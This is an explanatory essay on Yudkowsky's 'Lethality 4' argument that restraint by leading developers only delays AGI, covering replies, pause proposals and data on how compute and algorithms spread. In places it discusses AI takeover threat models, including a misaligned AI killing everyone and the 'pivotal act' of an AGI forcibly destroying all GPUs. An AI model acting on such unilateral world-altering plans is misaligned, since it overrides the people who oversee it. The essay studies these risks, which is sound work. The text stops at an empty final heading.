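# "We can't just decide not to build AGI": Yudkowsky's Lethality 4 and the replies to it

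## What Yudkowsky claimed in June 2022

On June 5, 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky posted *AGI Ruin* on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. The post is a numbered list of reasons, which he called lethalities, to expect that sufficiently advanced AI built by anything like the methods then in use would kill everyone on Earth. In the fourth, Lethality 4, Yudkowsky argued that people can't escape this danger just by deciding not to build the technology. He granted that the leading developers could all refrain, but said this would only postpone the day when somebody else could build it.

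Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Two months before publishing the list, he announced in an ostensible April Fool's joke that the institute's new strategy was "death with dignity", as Kraus recounts in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025). He introduced the list as a set of "individual rants", which he published because he had tried and failed to write something better organized. Lethality 4 is a single paragraph that gives no data for most of its claims, so evaluating it depends a good deal on how one reads it.

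### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Yudkowsky worries about AGI strong enough to destroy humanity. Alignment is the work of getting an AI to pursue aims compatible with human survival and with its builders' intentions. He set a very low bar for alignment and would accept a system that carried out some superhuman feat of engineering with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He thought the techniques of 2022 offered no significant chance of leaving any survivors.

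Developers produce a modern AI system through a training run, in which computers adjust the many numbers inside a program until it does better on a large set of examples. Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Most of the AI chips that do this arithmetic are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of processor first designed for video games. According to *The Problem*, an introductory essay on AI risk, a developer can sometimes get ten times the computing power simply by wiring together ten times as many GPUs.

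The computing cost of a run is therefore roughly the number of operations it needs multiplied by the price per operation. Better chips lower the price, and better methods reduce the number of operations, which researchers call algorithmic progress.

### The argument, premise by premise

Put in order, Lethality 4 runs like this:

1. GPUs are everywhere.
2. Researchers keep improving the algorithms and keep publishing the improvements.
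3. Two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five other actors can.
4. As time goes on, weaker and weaker actors, with a smaller and smaller share of the world's computing power, become able to build AGI and destroy the world.
5. So if all the powerful actors refrain together, they delay the time limit for solving alignment. They do not lift it.

The spread of GPUs and the habit of publishing were observable in 2022. Yudkowsky's figure of five actors in two years is a forecast that he does not derive. He probably did not mean it as a precise estimate, since elsewhere in the list he gives the interval before the next project destroys the world as six months, a year, or three years.

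Yudkowsky also assumes, mostly without saying so, that some capable actor will go ahead and build AGI. An actor who shared his view would see this as suicide and have no reason to do it, so his argument depends on some actors being able to build AGI and not believing it is dangerous. His example was Facebook AI Research, whose leaders, he wrote, vocally disdained all talk of AGI safety.

The premise becomes more plausible as the number of actors grows. If each capable actor independently has a 95% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them do is about 74% with six actors and about 8% with fifty. But a treaty or a shared scare would push their choices in the same direction, so they would not be independent. The chance that all hold back then need not fall so sharply as the number of actors grows.

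### The exception

Yudkowsky says the time limit would be lifted only if progress in computer hardware and software both came to "complete severe halts across the whole Earth". If just one stopped, the other would keep lowering the cost of a run. Researchers in any country left out of the halt could carry on and publish. Slowing progress would delay the same outcome but not prevent it.

Taken strictly, a halt of this kind only freezes the cost of AGI at its level when the halt begins, so someone still has to persuade or stop anyone who can already afford to build it. The exception therefore requires both that capable actors refrain and that the halt keep others from becoming capable. For the halt to work, "hardware progress" must also include making more chips of existing designs, since a patient buyer could otherwise stockpile them.

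Suppose, using illustrative round numbers, that AGI first costs $10 billion to train, that algorithmic progress halves the computation needed every year, and that the price of computation on chips halves every two years. After *t* years the cost is $10 billion divided by 2^(1.5*t*), so it falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year. The table gives the result for this case and for four kinds of slowdown.

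| What happens to progress | Yearly fall in cost | Years until $1 billion is enough | Cost after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both continue | 2.8-fold | 2.2 | $55 million |
| Both run at half the rate | 1.7-fold | 4.4 | $740 million |
| Hardware stops, algorithms continue | 2-fold | 3.3 | $310 million |
| Algorithms stop, hardware continues | 1.4-fold | 6.6 | $1.8 billion |
| Both stop | none | never | $10 billion |

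If every actor with $10 billion to spend refrains and nothing else changes, an actor with $1 billion reaches the same capability after 2.2 years, and one with $100 million after another 2.2. Halving both rates doubles each wait. Only the last row, which shows the exception, has no date.

The example also assumes, as Lethality 4 does, that progress continues at the same rate regardless of what the leaders do. But leading developers do some of the research that makes algorithms more efficient, and they buy a lot of chips. If they gave up that research along with the final training run, or merely stopped publishing it, the rates would drop. The delay would then be longer than 2.2 years, though still finite on Yudkowsky's premises.

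### A weak claim and a strong one

The paragraph could mean either that restraint by the big actors would only delay AGI (the weak reading) or that nobody can halt its development at all (the strong reading).

The wording favors the weak reading. Yudkowsky writes that "we can't just" decide against AGI, then names the condition under which the time limit would lift. He describes how poor cooperation was in 2022 but doesn't argue that the world could never meet that condition. In *Summary of "AGI Ruin"*, a plain-language digest, another writer interprets the point the same way, saying that a complete halt would be "very difficult" because everyone in the world would have to agree to it, and that progress would only slow if just some organizations stopped. Yudkowsky's later conduct also fits this reading. He publicly called for a worldwide shutdown in 2023, and *Can a technology really be stopped?*,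 a page on the website of the 2025 book he wrote with Nate Soares, proposes that governments make sure nobody uses AI chips to develop more capable AIs.

Parts of the list outside Lethality 4 give the strong reading some support. In the heading over the first nine points, Yudkowsky denies that there is "any visible option" of everyone retreating to safe, weak systems. The word "visible" allows that an option could appear later, but the points that follow Lethality 4 rely on something closer to the strong claim.

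### What the rest of the list builds on it

Lethality 4 sets a deadline. In point 3, Yudkowsky argues that developers must align the first dangerous AI on the first attempt, since a failure would kill everyone who might have learned from it. Together, the two points give developers a deadline and no retries. Yudkowsky notes that either constraint alone would be a terrifying challenge by historical standards, whether people had a time limit but unlimited safe experiments on the full-strength system, or a single attempt but unlimited time.

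In point 5 he argues that a developer who builds only a weak, harmless AI does not make other laboratories' AI any safer. A sponge is harmless too, he remarks, but building one does not stop Facebook AI Research from destroying the world six months later. In *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin and Denkenberger make the same distinction between local solutions, which align or confine a particular AI, and global solutions, which ensure that no AI anywhere on Earth is dangerous. They find far fewer proposals for global solutions.

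Yudkowsky's own global solution, in point 6, is the "pivotal act", a single very large action by an aligned AGI that prevents anyone else from building an unaligned one, taken while only one or a few actors have AGI. His usual example is burning all the GPUs in the world. He says that he does not advocate this and offers it as a mild overestimate of the rough level of power the real act would take. In point 7 he argues that no weak pivotal act exists. Preventing every other AGI takes a lot of power, so a system able to do it cannot be safe simply because it is weak. If a safe, weak AI could manage the act, one would also have to explain why people had not already done it themselves.

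The weak reading is no longer enough for this step. A lasting treaty that stopped hardware and software progress everywhere would achieve the purpose of the pivotal act without an AGI. To get from a deadline to the need for a pivotal act, Yudkowsky therefore has to rule out such a treaty. He does so in a parenthesis in point 7, where he says that people cannot solve the problem now because other actors of roughly equal strength oppose them. This is a judgment about the politics of 2022, and someone who rejects it can accept every premise of Lethality 4 and still deny that anyone must use an AGI to stop all the others.

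Yudkowsky's preamble also gives a reason to value delay more than the phrase "just delays" suggests. He writes that he does not consider any of the difficulties impossible for human science, given a hundred years and unlimited retries. But nobody yet knows the simple ideas that work, and such ideas can take a long time to find. His example is the function that each unit of a neural network applies to its input. For decades most researchers used the sigmoid, which is complicated and fragile and passes training signals poorly through many layers. The ReLU, which returns the input if it is positive and zero otherwise, works much better but came into general use only later.

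Yudkowsky says humanity lacks both time and retries. Restraint would provide some time but no retries on dangerous systems, although he grants that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker ones beforehand. He gives no figure for how much five extra years would help, which depends on how far alignment research can get on that information alone.

### The 2008 version

Yudkowsky had published much of this fourteen years earlier in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in an Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophes. He sorted strategies there by how many people have to cooperate. A local strategy needs only one determined group with funding. A majoritarian strategy needs most people to go along, which usually means decades of political work. A unanimous strategy needs everyone, and he called it impossible. He classed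 slowing a dangerous technology as a difficult majoritarian task and said that halting one tended to require unanimity.

He argued that a majority is enough only where no single defector can do catastrophic damage to the whole world. Where one can, he compared the situation to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs eventually comes up. The chapter also contains an early version of point 5: AIs that choose to stay below a fixed level of ability "cancel out of the equation" if they can neither defeat the uncapped ones nor prevent people from building them. He preferred a difficult local strategy, which was to make the first superintelligent AI friendly. The idea of a pivotal act comes fairly directly from that strategy.

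By 2022, Yudkowsky had dropped the word "impossible" from the passage on halting and replaced it with a condition. He also put more emphasis on hardware. In 2008 he thought it extremely questionable that large computers were what made AI possible, and he saw missing knowledge as the real barrier. He could imagine regulators controlling a small set of very expensive supercomputers, but he expected little from it, since "yesterday's supercomputer is tomorrow's laptop". He thought nuclear proliferation was a poor comparison, because inspectors there can concentrate on plutonium and enriched uranium, while the raw materials for AI were already in wristwatches and dishwashers. Lethality 4 mentions GPUs first and ranks actors by their share of total computing power. If AGI takes many specialized chips, inspectors do have something large and physical to look for, at least while a training run still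 costs billions.

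## The first replies and Yudkowsky's call for a worldwide shutdown, 2022 to 2023

Most people who replied to Lethality 4 in 2022 accepted that somebody would build AGI eventually. They disputed how soon others would catch up with the leader, and whether a delay of a few years was worth as little as Yudkowsky's wording suggested.

### How quickly others could follow

In *On AGI Ruin* (2022), Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with much of the list but was least convinced that five more groups would be able to build AGI within two years of the first. He thought this would require that no deep insight remained to be found, or that any such insight would leak or be rediscovered elsewhere almost at once. The sixth-best group would also have to be nearly as competent as the best. A leader with a secret method or unwritten skills might stay ahead for much longer.

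He granted that several groups had recently built image generators at about the same time. But he pointed to ideas that anyone could have had years earlier, and to inventors who announced their discoveries and were ignored. He suspected that Yudkowsky was assuming that others would steal the leader's code, which requires thieves who know what to steal and can use it.

Yudkowsky's example of the ReLU supports this up to a point. It was slow to catch on, but once its advantages were public, anyone could copy it in a line of code. So a hard-to-find insight gives a long lead only while it stays secret. Mowshowitz's objection casts more doubt on the two-year figure than on the conclusion, and he said himself that "there is still some time limit."

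A commenter under the original post complained that some readers were tempted by a sleight of hand. These readers started from two claims the commenter thought obviously true, that people will build AGI eventually and that many actors will be able to soon after the first, and concluded that nobody could delay it at all, which doesn't follow. The commenter added that the laboratories all learned from one another's publications, so keeping a single result private might delay every one of them by a few days. This partly uses Yudkowsky's own premise about publishing as an argument against him.

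### Whether the world could cooperate

In August 2022, eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave their views on Yudkowsky's whole list. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* puts Lethality 4 among the points that most divided them. They published four comments on it, three marked "unclear" and one marked "mostly disagree".

One person who voted unclear thought that a lot depended on the next decade and that people might be able to buy time. Another thought that worldwide cooperation would be very difficult, but that Western labs could feasibly cooperate and that this might be enough, especially if AGI was close. (It would be enough only if developers elsewhere were well behind.) The third called cooperation unlikely but noted that extreme things happen in politics in extreme circumstances. The person who mostly disagreed did so "more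 on principle than via seeing a stable solution", and accepted that "just" deciding wouldn't work.

Some of the eight people rated one-line summaries instead of the original text. The summary for this point, labelled "Can't cooperate to avoid AGI", was that the world can't just decide not to build AGI. It omits both the deadline and the exception, and is closer to the strong reading than Yudkowsky's paragraph is. A person could reject the summary and still agree that restraint by the big developers only buys time.

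The team also named as a crux whether global cooperation is so difficult that an AGI would have to deploy powerful new technology to make it work. Anyone who thinks it isn't that difficult will see little need for a pivotal act. One member thought people could end the period of acute risk without an AGI.

Scott Alexander doubted the value of restraint for a different reason. He argued on his blog Astral Codex Ten (2022) that the wrong companies would practice it. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had founders who worried about AI safety. A campaign to shame AI companies would hurt these three most, because they were the most sensitive to it, and would hand the lead to companies that cared less, such as Facebook. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. He also feared losing the companies' goodwill, since they paid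 for safety teams and gave those teams access to the latest models.

Alexander made the dates up and admitted that the true gap might be thirty years, long enough for a revolution in alignment. His argument holds only if the gap is short and the careful developer's precautions make a real difference. He said an agreement with China sounded really hard, but when specialists in AI policy asked whether it was harder than solving alignment, he conceded their point.

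### Grace on restraint and delay

Katja Grace took up that comparison in December in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). She complained that people worried about AI were eager to work on enormous technical problems but dismissed enormous political ones. She guessed that people should try to slow AI, but she wasn't sure. She mainly wanted them to think about the idea before dismissing it.

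As evidence against inevitability, she listed technologies that she guessed had substantial economic value but that people had held back out of caution or ethics. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year. The list also includes nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. Countries barely pursue human cloning even though they never explicitly coordinated to avoid it. Even where nobody objects, she argued, profit can be a weak incentive. Alexander Fleming noticed what mold did to bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

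Some of these restraints were brief and others have no end date. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett counted the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research as brief. He counted the bans on cloning and human germline editing as open-ended, along with the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests, which became a treaty in 1963. He thought it unclear whether governments would ever lift the open-ended bans, unless enforcing them became infeasible.

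This is good evidence that societies can slow valuable technologies, and that the rates of progress in Yudkowsky's argument are therefore partly a matter of choice. It is weaker evidence that they can achieve his exception, a worldwide halt to progress in hardware and software. A scientist in China edited the genes of babies despite the norm against it, and went to prison. The norm could survive because his breach harmed few people. A ban on AGI could not recover in the same way if a single violation produced an unaligned AGI that killed everyone.

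Grace also objected to treating any finite delay as no delay. She quoted Lethality 4 in a note to her remark that huge efforts might gain only a couple of years, and argued that even this could be very valuable. Alignment research and all other efforts to improve the situation would continue during that time. Governments and public opinion can also change, sometimes within weeks, as opinion did in February 2020 when Covid was spreading. If people came to share the worry during a year of delay, that could lead to further delay. She also suspected that regulation and public distaste usually slow things by much more than a year or two.

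Part of her answer to Alexander concerned who "we" referred to. If campaigning would damage the AI safety community's friendships, she argued, other people could campaign instead. If the United States would accept limits but feared that China wouldn't, China was in an excellent position to propose them. She also argued that when nobody is close to solving alignment, it matters less whether a careful or a careless team finishes first.

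### The race as a game

People who say a country or company must race usually have an arms race in mind, in which arming is the better move whatever the other side does. Grace pointed out that the incentives change if the weapon may kill its owner.

In her game, two players each either build AGI or abstain. Building lowers a player's payoff by 1. If anyone builds, there is a chance *p* of doom, which lowers each player's payoff by 10. If they survive, a lone builder takes 10 from the other player, while two builders take nothing from each other. The table gives one player's expected payoff.

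| What happens | Payoff | Payoff if *p* is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Builds alone | 9 − 20*p* | −1 |
| Both build | −1 − 10*p* | −6 |
| Abstains while the other builds | −10 | −10 |
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |

At a 50% chance of doom, each player does better by matching what it expects the other to do. If it expects the other to build, building too means a loss of 6 instead of 10. Mutual restraint is therefore stable once each player trusts the other to abstain.

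Other values of *p* give different games. Building is the better choice against an abstainer when 9 − 20*p* is above zero, which means a chance of doom below 45%. It is the better choice against a builder when −1 − 10*p* is above −10, which means a chance of doom below 90%. So below 45%, both players build whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. From 45% to 90%, each does best by matching the other's choice. Above 90%, neither builds, whatever the other does.

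In the middle range, a player's best choice depends a lot on how much they trust the other not to build. At a 50% chance of doom, building is the better bet if a player thinks the other is more than 20% likely to build. At a 70% chance of doom, that threshold rises to about 71%.

Grace stressed that she had made up the numbers and that extinction is much worse than ten times the cost of the research. If doom is counted as a loss of 100 instead of 10, the lower threshold drops from 45% to about 8%, and mutual restraint is stable over nearly the whole range. But the upper threshold stays at 90%, because in this game a second builder adds no danger beyond what the first has created. Someone who is sure the other side will build still has a reason to build too.

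The game also gives both players the same estimate of the danger, whereas Lethality 4 is about actors who do not believe in it. Suppose one player puts the chance of doom at 5% and the other at 70%, with Grace's original payoffs. The first builds regardless. The second knows this and expects to lose 8 by building and 10 by abstaining, so it builds too. A single unconvinced player can therefore lead another to build, even if the other thinks the project will probably kill everybody.

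Grace proposed persuading people that AI is dangerous. She argued that if it is as dangerous as Yudkowsky thinks, the world could avoid building it the way it avoids eating sand, without a treaty, because hardly anyone would want to. She guessed that convincing the ten most relevant laboratory leaders would bring a decent slowdown, though she said she had little evidence for this. She was encouraged by a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave AI a 5–10% chance of destroying humanity, although under her original payoffs a player with that belief would always build AI.

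Grace also tried a more complicated model in which players divide their effort between safety and speed. In one case, unaligned AGI had only a 7% chance of causing doom, the opponent put everything into speed, and half of any safety work carried over to the other side. A player in that position did best by giving up the race and working only on safety, because making the likely winner safer was worth more than a chance of winning. Grace did not think the models were very good, but they do show that "the others will build it anyway" does not by itself settle whether to race.

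### The pause letter and the TIME article

In March 2023 an open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Business Insider reported 1,125 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. In TIME he wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. It had taken more than sixty years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take at least half as long. In 2022 he had left open how much delay would help, and this estimate suggests that a pause would have to last decades.

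Yudkowsky asked for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the large GPU clusters and track every GPU sold. They would also limit the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, and lower the limit as algorithms became more efficient.

This closely follows the exception in Lethality 4, but the article does not ask for an end to algorithms research or chip design. The falling limit is meant to offset better algorithms, and how long it could do so depends on how fast they improve. At the rates of progress in the earlier example, the limit has to fall about a thousandfold in ten years, and the cost of a run at the limit falls from $100 million to about $3,000. Inspectors can find a $100 million cluster, but they would have a hard time watching everyone with $3,000 to spend, which is a reason for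 later treaty drafts to restrict research as well.

The exception also requires the halt to be worldwide, and Yudkowsky proposed to enforce one without every country's consent. He wrote that countries in the agreement should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. When critics said that he was calling for nuclear strikes, he replied that he meant conventional strikes on data centers, carried out even if a nuclear power threatened to retaliate. He granted that most treaties bind only those who sign them and that his proposal was extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 attack on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. He thought a plan would be impossible if it needed every country's signature, but that a coalition of nuclear powers could conceivably decide to act.

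### Whether Yudkowsky changed his mind

In a September 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky said that at any remotely plausible level of coordination, humanity had a technical problem. Under his "death with dignity" post, he suggested that people who hoped for a policy solution should first try to ban gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous, and then try the much harder case of AGI. By March 2023 he was asking for a ban on AGI.

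Two days after the article appeared, Yudkowsky added a note to the TIME text saying that he did not expect governments to adopt the policy and that he expected everyone to die. He had spent twenty years looking for other options because he doubted that this last resort was available. Later, on LessWrong, he explained that he had been arguing against people who thought policy would prevent disaster, and that he still didn't think it an easy solution but saw nothing else left. In the article, he did mention a "tiny flash of hope", which came from hearing that people outside the industry, when told of the danger, tended to say that maybe nobody should build AGI.

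His institute, MIRI, revised its estimate more openly. MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* describes "a glimmer of hope" because policymakers had begun to discuss extinction seriously since the release of ChatGPT, and government regulation now appeared more likely. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* adds that MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about international agreements to stop frontier AI for a very long time. The objective in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* is to convince the major powers to shut down frontier development worldwide. These positions are consistent with Lethality 4 on the weak reading, because MIRI kept the condition that Yudkowsky had named and raised its estimate of the chance that governments would meet it.

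### The objection that a pause would backfire

By September 2023, some people who worked on alignment opposed a pause. Nora Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that a pause would increase the danger in several ways.

One is overhang, the unused potential that builds up if chips keep improving while training stops. Belrose noted that the GPU computing power a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years from 2006 to 2021. At that rate, hardware alone would make AI systems 16 times faster after ten years of pause and 256 times faster after twenty. If governments then lifted the ban all at once, capabilities could jump, leaving little time to notice and correct mistakes. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued on LessWrong that better chips and algorithms accumulated during a delay would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over.

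The size of the jump depends on how the pause ends and what it covers. One reply was that a pause might never have to end abruptly, because better algorithms could gradually get developers to AGI under a fixed limit on training. That would avoid the jump, but the limit would then not prevent AGI. If the pause also covered chip production, no hardware would accumulate, but Belrose thought this politically unlikely because GPUs have so many other uses. *We're Not Ready* favored a worldwide pause that included hardware, though it was less certain that a partial pause was good.

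Belrose's second worry was that a pause would confine alignment researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, when engineers learn by testing and correcting. Before 2020, she wrote, these researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on, and their theories had aged badly. A critic answered that the failure of the earlier work did not show that the newer methods would succeed, since both may fail if the problem is as hard as MIRI believes. Grace had already allowed that safety research might go better with more advanced systems, in which case it would be wiser to slow down later, but she thought the question could go either way.

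Like Alexander, Belrose also expected a pause to burden careful developers most. The least cautious researchers would move to laboratories in countries without a pause, or work for them remotely, and those governments would invest more to get ahead. Progress there would limit how long the other countries could pause. This argument is very close to Lethality 4, but Yudkowsky concluded from it that a halt must cover the whole world, while Belrose concluded that governments should not attempt one.

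Belrose opposed a worldwide pause even if it could work, because she feared that the authority needed to enforce it would become a permanent tyranny. In the discussion under her essay, she put the chance of that at roughly 30–40% if the pause succeeded, and the risk of existential catastrophe from an alignment failure at 1–2%. On those figures a successful pause would do more harm than good, though it would be worth the risk if extinction were otherwise nearly certain, as Yudkowsky believed. Another participant objected that treaties had mostly contained nuclear weapons without producing a world government. Belrose did not rule out an ordinary treaty, but thought that enforcement would very likely require global governance.

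## How far the ability to build frontier AI has spread since 2022

Nobody can count the actors able to destroy the world with AI, because nobody has yet seen a system that could do it. The nearest substitute is to count the developers who have matched the leading models of the day, and to record how long they took and what they needed. This is a rough measure, because a developer who can reproduce last year's best model may still be unable to build AGI, especially if that takes an idea nobody has published. But Yudkowsky's premises about chips, algorithms and the number of capable actors can each be partly measured, and researchers have done a good deal of that work since 2022.

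### Chips

GPUs are widespread, but few companies have very large numbers of them. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100. The data miss some owners, so the exact share is uncertain.

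A developer doesn't have to own chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, up from about 100,000 two years earlier. The next four were Google DeepMind with 1.6 million, Anthropic with 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory with 1 million and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, with 0.6 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 10–15% of the world's working supply, and that all five together were probably using under half.

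Those figures imply a world total of very roughly 12 to 17 million H100-equivalents. Going by the figures in Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), a frontier training run in 2025 used something like 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. (Barnett works at MIRI and is not the Matthew Barnett who wrote about an indefinite pause.) A single run therefore takes less than 1% of the world's AI chips. The 29% that the five big owners don't hold would be enough for dozens of runs, if anyone could gather them in one place.

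But a developer needs chips for more than the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research and development computing for experiments. A newcomer who could afford only that final run would already need to know how to train the model.

The supply of new chips is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips on the market. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, including those that Google and Amazon design for themselves. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells. Huawei has its own AI chips made in China on older equipment, but almost anyone else who wants many new chips depends on Nvidia, TSMC and ASML.

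So the first premise of Lethality 4, that GPUs are everywhere, is true of GPUs in general but mostly false of the quantities needed for frontier training in 2025. Yudkowsky's argument depends on better algorithms eventually reducing that requirement to what weaker actors have.

### Algorithms

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues, was the standard estimate of how fast the computation needed for a given performance falls. They fitted a statistical model to about 230 language models and concluded that it halved roughly every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year.

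In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where the gains in training efficiency had come from. They took a small modern language model, swapped older components back in one at a time, and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same error. Most of the newer components helped little. A better activation function made training 1.17 times as efficient, and newer learning-rate schedules improved efficiency by less than 5%. Together with estimates from other papers, these improvements amounted to a gain of less than 100-fold, whereas Ho and colleagues had found a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

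They found most of the missing gain when they varied the size of the training run. Until 2017 the leading language models were mostly LSTMs, which read a text one word at a time. Transformers, which replaced them, process all the words at once. In runs of about 10¹⁵ FLOP, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less computation than an LSTM to reach the same result. To reach a harder target, which takes a larger run, it needed 26 times less.

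Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this to a frontier run of 2 × 10²³ FLOP and estimated a total gain over LSTMs of about 21,400-fold. Measured on a logarithmic scale, 91% of the gain came from the transformer and a better rule for dividing computation between model size and training data, both of which help more in larger runs. The estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates across more than six orders of magnitude from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters. They also acknowledge that better settings for large LSTMs might be found, which would narrow the gap.

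In Lethality 4, Yudkowsky treats algorithmic progress as reducing the compute that everybody needs. If these results hold, the reduction is much larger for developers with big compute budgets than for those with small ones. The switch to modern transformers made training perhaps six times more compute-efficient for a researcher limited to tiny runs, and thousands of times more efficient for a frontier developer.

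The measured rate of efficiency gains can also overstate how quickly weaker actors will catch up, because some of it probably comes from leaders making their training runs bigger. Suppose everyone already uses transformers and nobody invents anything new, but the leaders keep scaling up. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM still appears to improve, by about 63% a year in one calculation by Gundlach and colleagues, yet a follower needs as much computation as before to reproduce last year's best model. Over the whole period from 2012 to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues still account for a 2.2-fold gain each year, slightly more than the yearly halving in the earlier cost example, but a follower could not necessarily count on that rate.

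Some algorithmic improvements help at every scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) reports a gain of up to 3.5-fold from combining several of them in small experiments. The paper also points to DeepSeek, a Chinese company working under American export controls on chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million GPU-hours. Meta had used 30.8 million, on better chips, to train Llama 3.1 405B, which came out five months earlier and was no stronger. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, and the two models differ in many ways. The whole elevenfold difference therefore shouldn't be credited to algorithms, but even a fraction of it is a large reduction in computing for five months.

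Barnett instead asked how much computation it takes to invent an improvement in the first place. He catalogued 36 innovations used in training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated from the original papers how many operations and how much hardware each had needed. He then considered two strict caps, one limiting researchers to the total computation OpenAI used to train its 2019 model GPT-2, and the other limiting them to eight H100s. Under either cap, researchers could still have developed about half of the innovations. Nine of the 36 needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

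His estimates leave out failed experiments and most of the later tests of whether an idea works in large models, so the true amount of compute was higher. Researchers working under a cap would presumably use compute more sparingly, though. The number of operations used to develop a typical innovation grew 2.5-fold a year, and if that continues to 2028, the median innovation will need about 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level might slow research down.

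The transformer shows how Barnett's result fits with that of Gundlach and colleagues. Its inventors trained all their models on a single machine with eight GPUs, but it most benefits developers with tens of thousands. Researchers can often discover an improvement with far less compute than it takes to exploit it. This supports Yudkowsky's assumption that algorithms would keep improving after the big developers gave up their largest runs, but it counts against his picture of ever weaker actors getting the full benefit.

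### Who benefits when training gets cheaper

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of improvements in chips and algorithms. The access effect is that a given level of performance requires less spending on computation over time, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that the same spending buys higher performance. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. By then the largest developers were spending their money on better models.

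Followers reach the old frontier while the leaders move to a new one, and Pilz and colleagues expect large investors to encounter dangerous capabilities first. They think leaders could make use of the time before others reach those capabilities, for example by using their stronger models to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. But they accept that attackers may have a large advantage in some fields, such as biotechnology.

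Lethality 4 is mainly about access. If AI becomes able to kill everyone at some fixed level of ability, the leader being further ahead does not help when the sixth developer reaches that level. Restraint makes the access effect matter more, because leaders who stop give up the performance effect while everyone else can keep advancing toward the level where the leaders stopped.

### Two years and five others

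GPT-4 is a reasonable test of Yudkowsky's forecast. OpenAI released it in March 2023, nine months after he published the list, and it was clearly ahead of any other publicly available model. Within 21 months, five other companies had announced models that roughly matched or beat its original benchmark scores.

| Company | Model | Announced | Months after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 9 |
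| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 12 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 16 |
| xAI | Grok-2 | August 2024 | 17 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 21 |

Individual rows are debatable. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, rates Llama 3.1 lower, finding that it only closed the gap with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo on the firm's composite of benchmarks. It agrees about DeepSeek-V3, which came within 1.4 points of GPT-4o, a later and better OpenAI model. The starting date is also debatable. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and the fifth follower took 28 months from then.

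Yudkowsky's guess was about right, and in this case Mowshowitz was too skeptical of it. OpenAI published almost nothing about how it made GPT-4, but this didn't delay other developers for long. They were probably helped by GPT-4's use of a well-known architecture and by its release, which proved that such a model could be built. GPT-4 doesn't test the case Mowshowitz had raised, in which the leader has a secret insight.

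The test gives less support to the premise about weaker and weaker actors. Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) are four of the five developers on Epoch AI's list of the biggest users of computing power. They caught up with OpenAI partly by spending enormous amounts. DeepSeek fits Yudkowsky's description best, but even it had thousands of advanced chips.

However, weaker actors can get a model without being able to build one. Meta and DeepSeek released their models with open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters, run them and modify them. A developer can't take a model back after releasing its weights.

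### How far behind the followers are now

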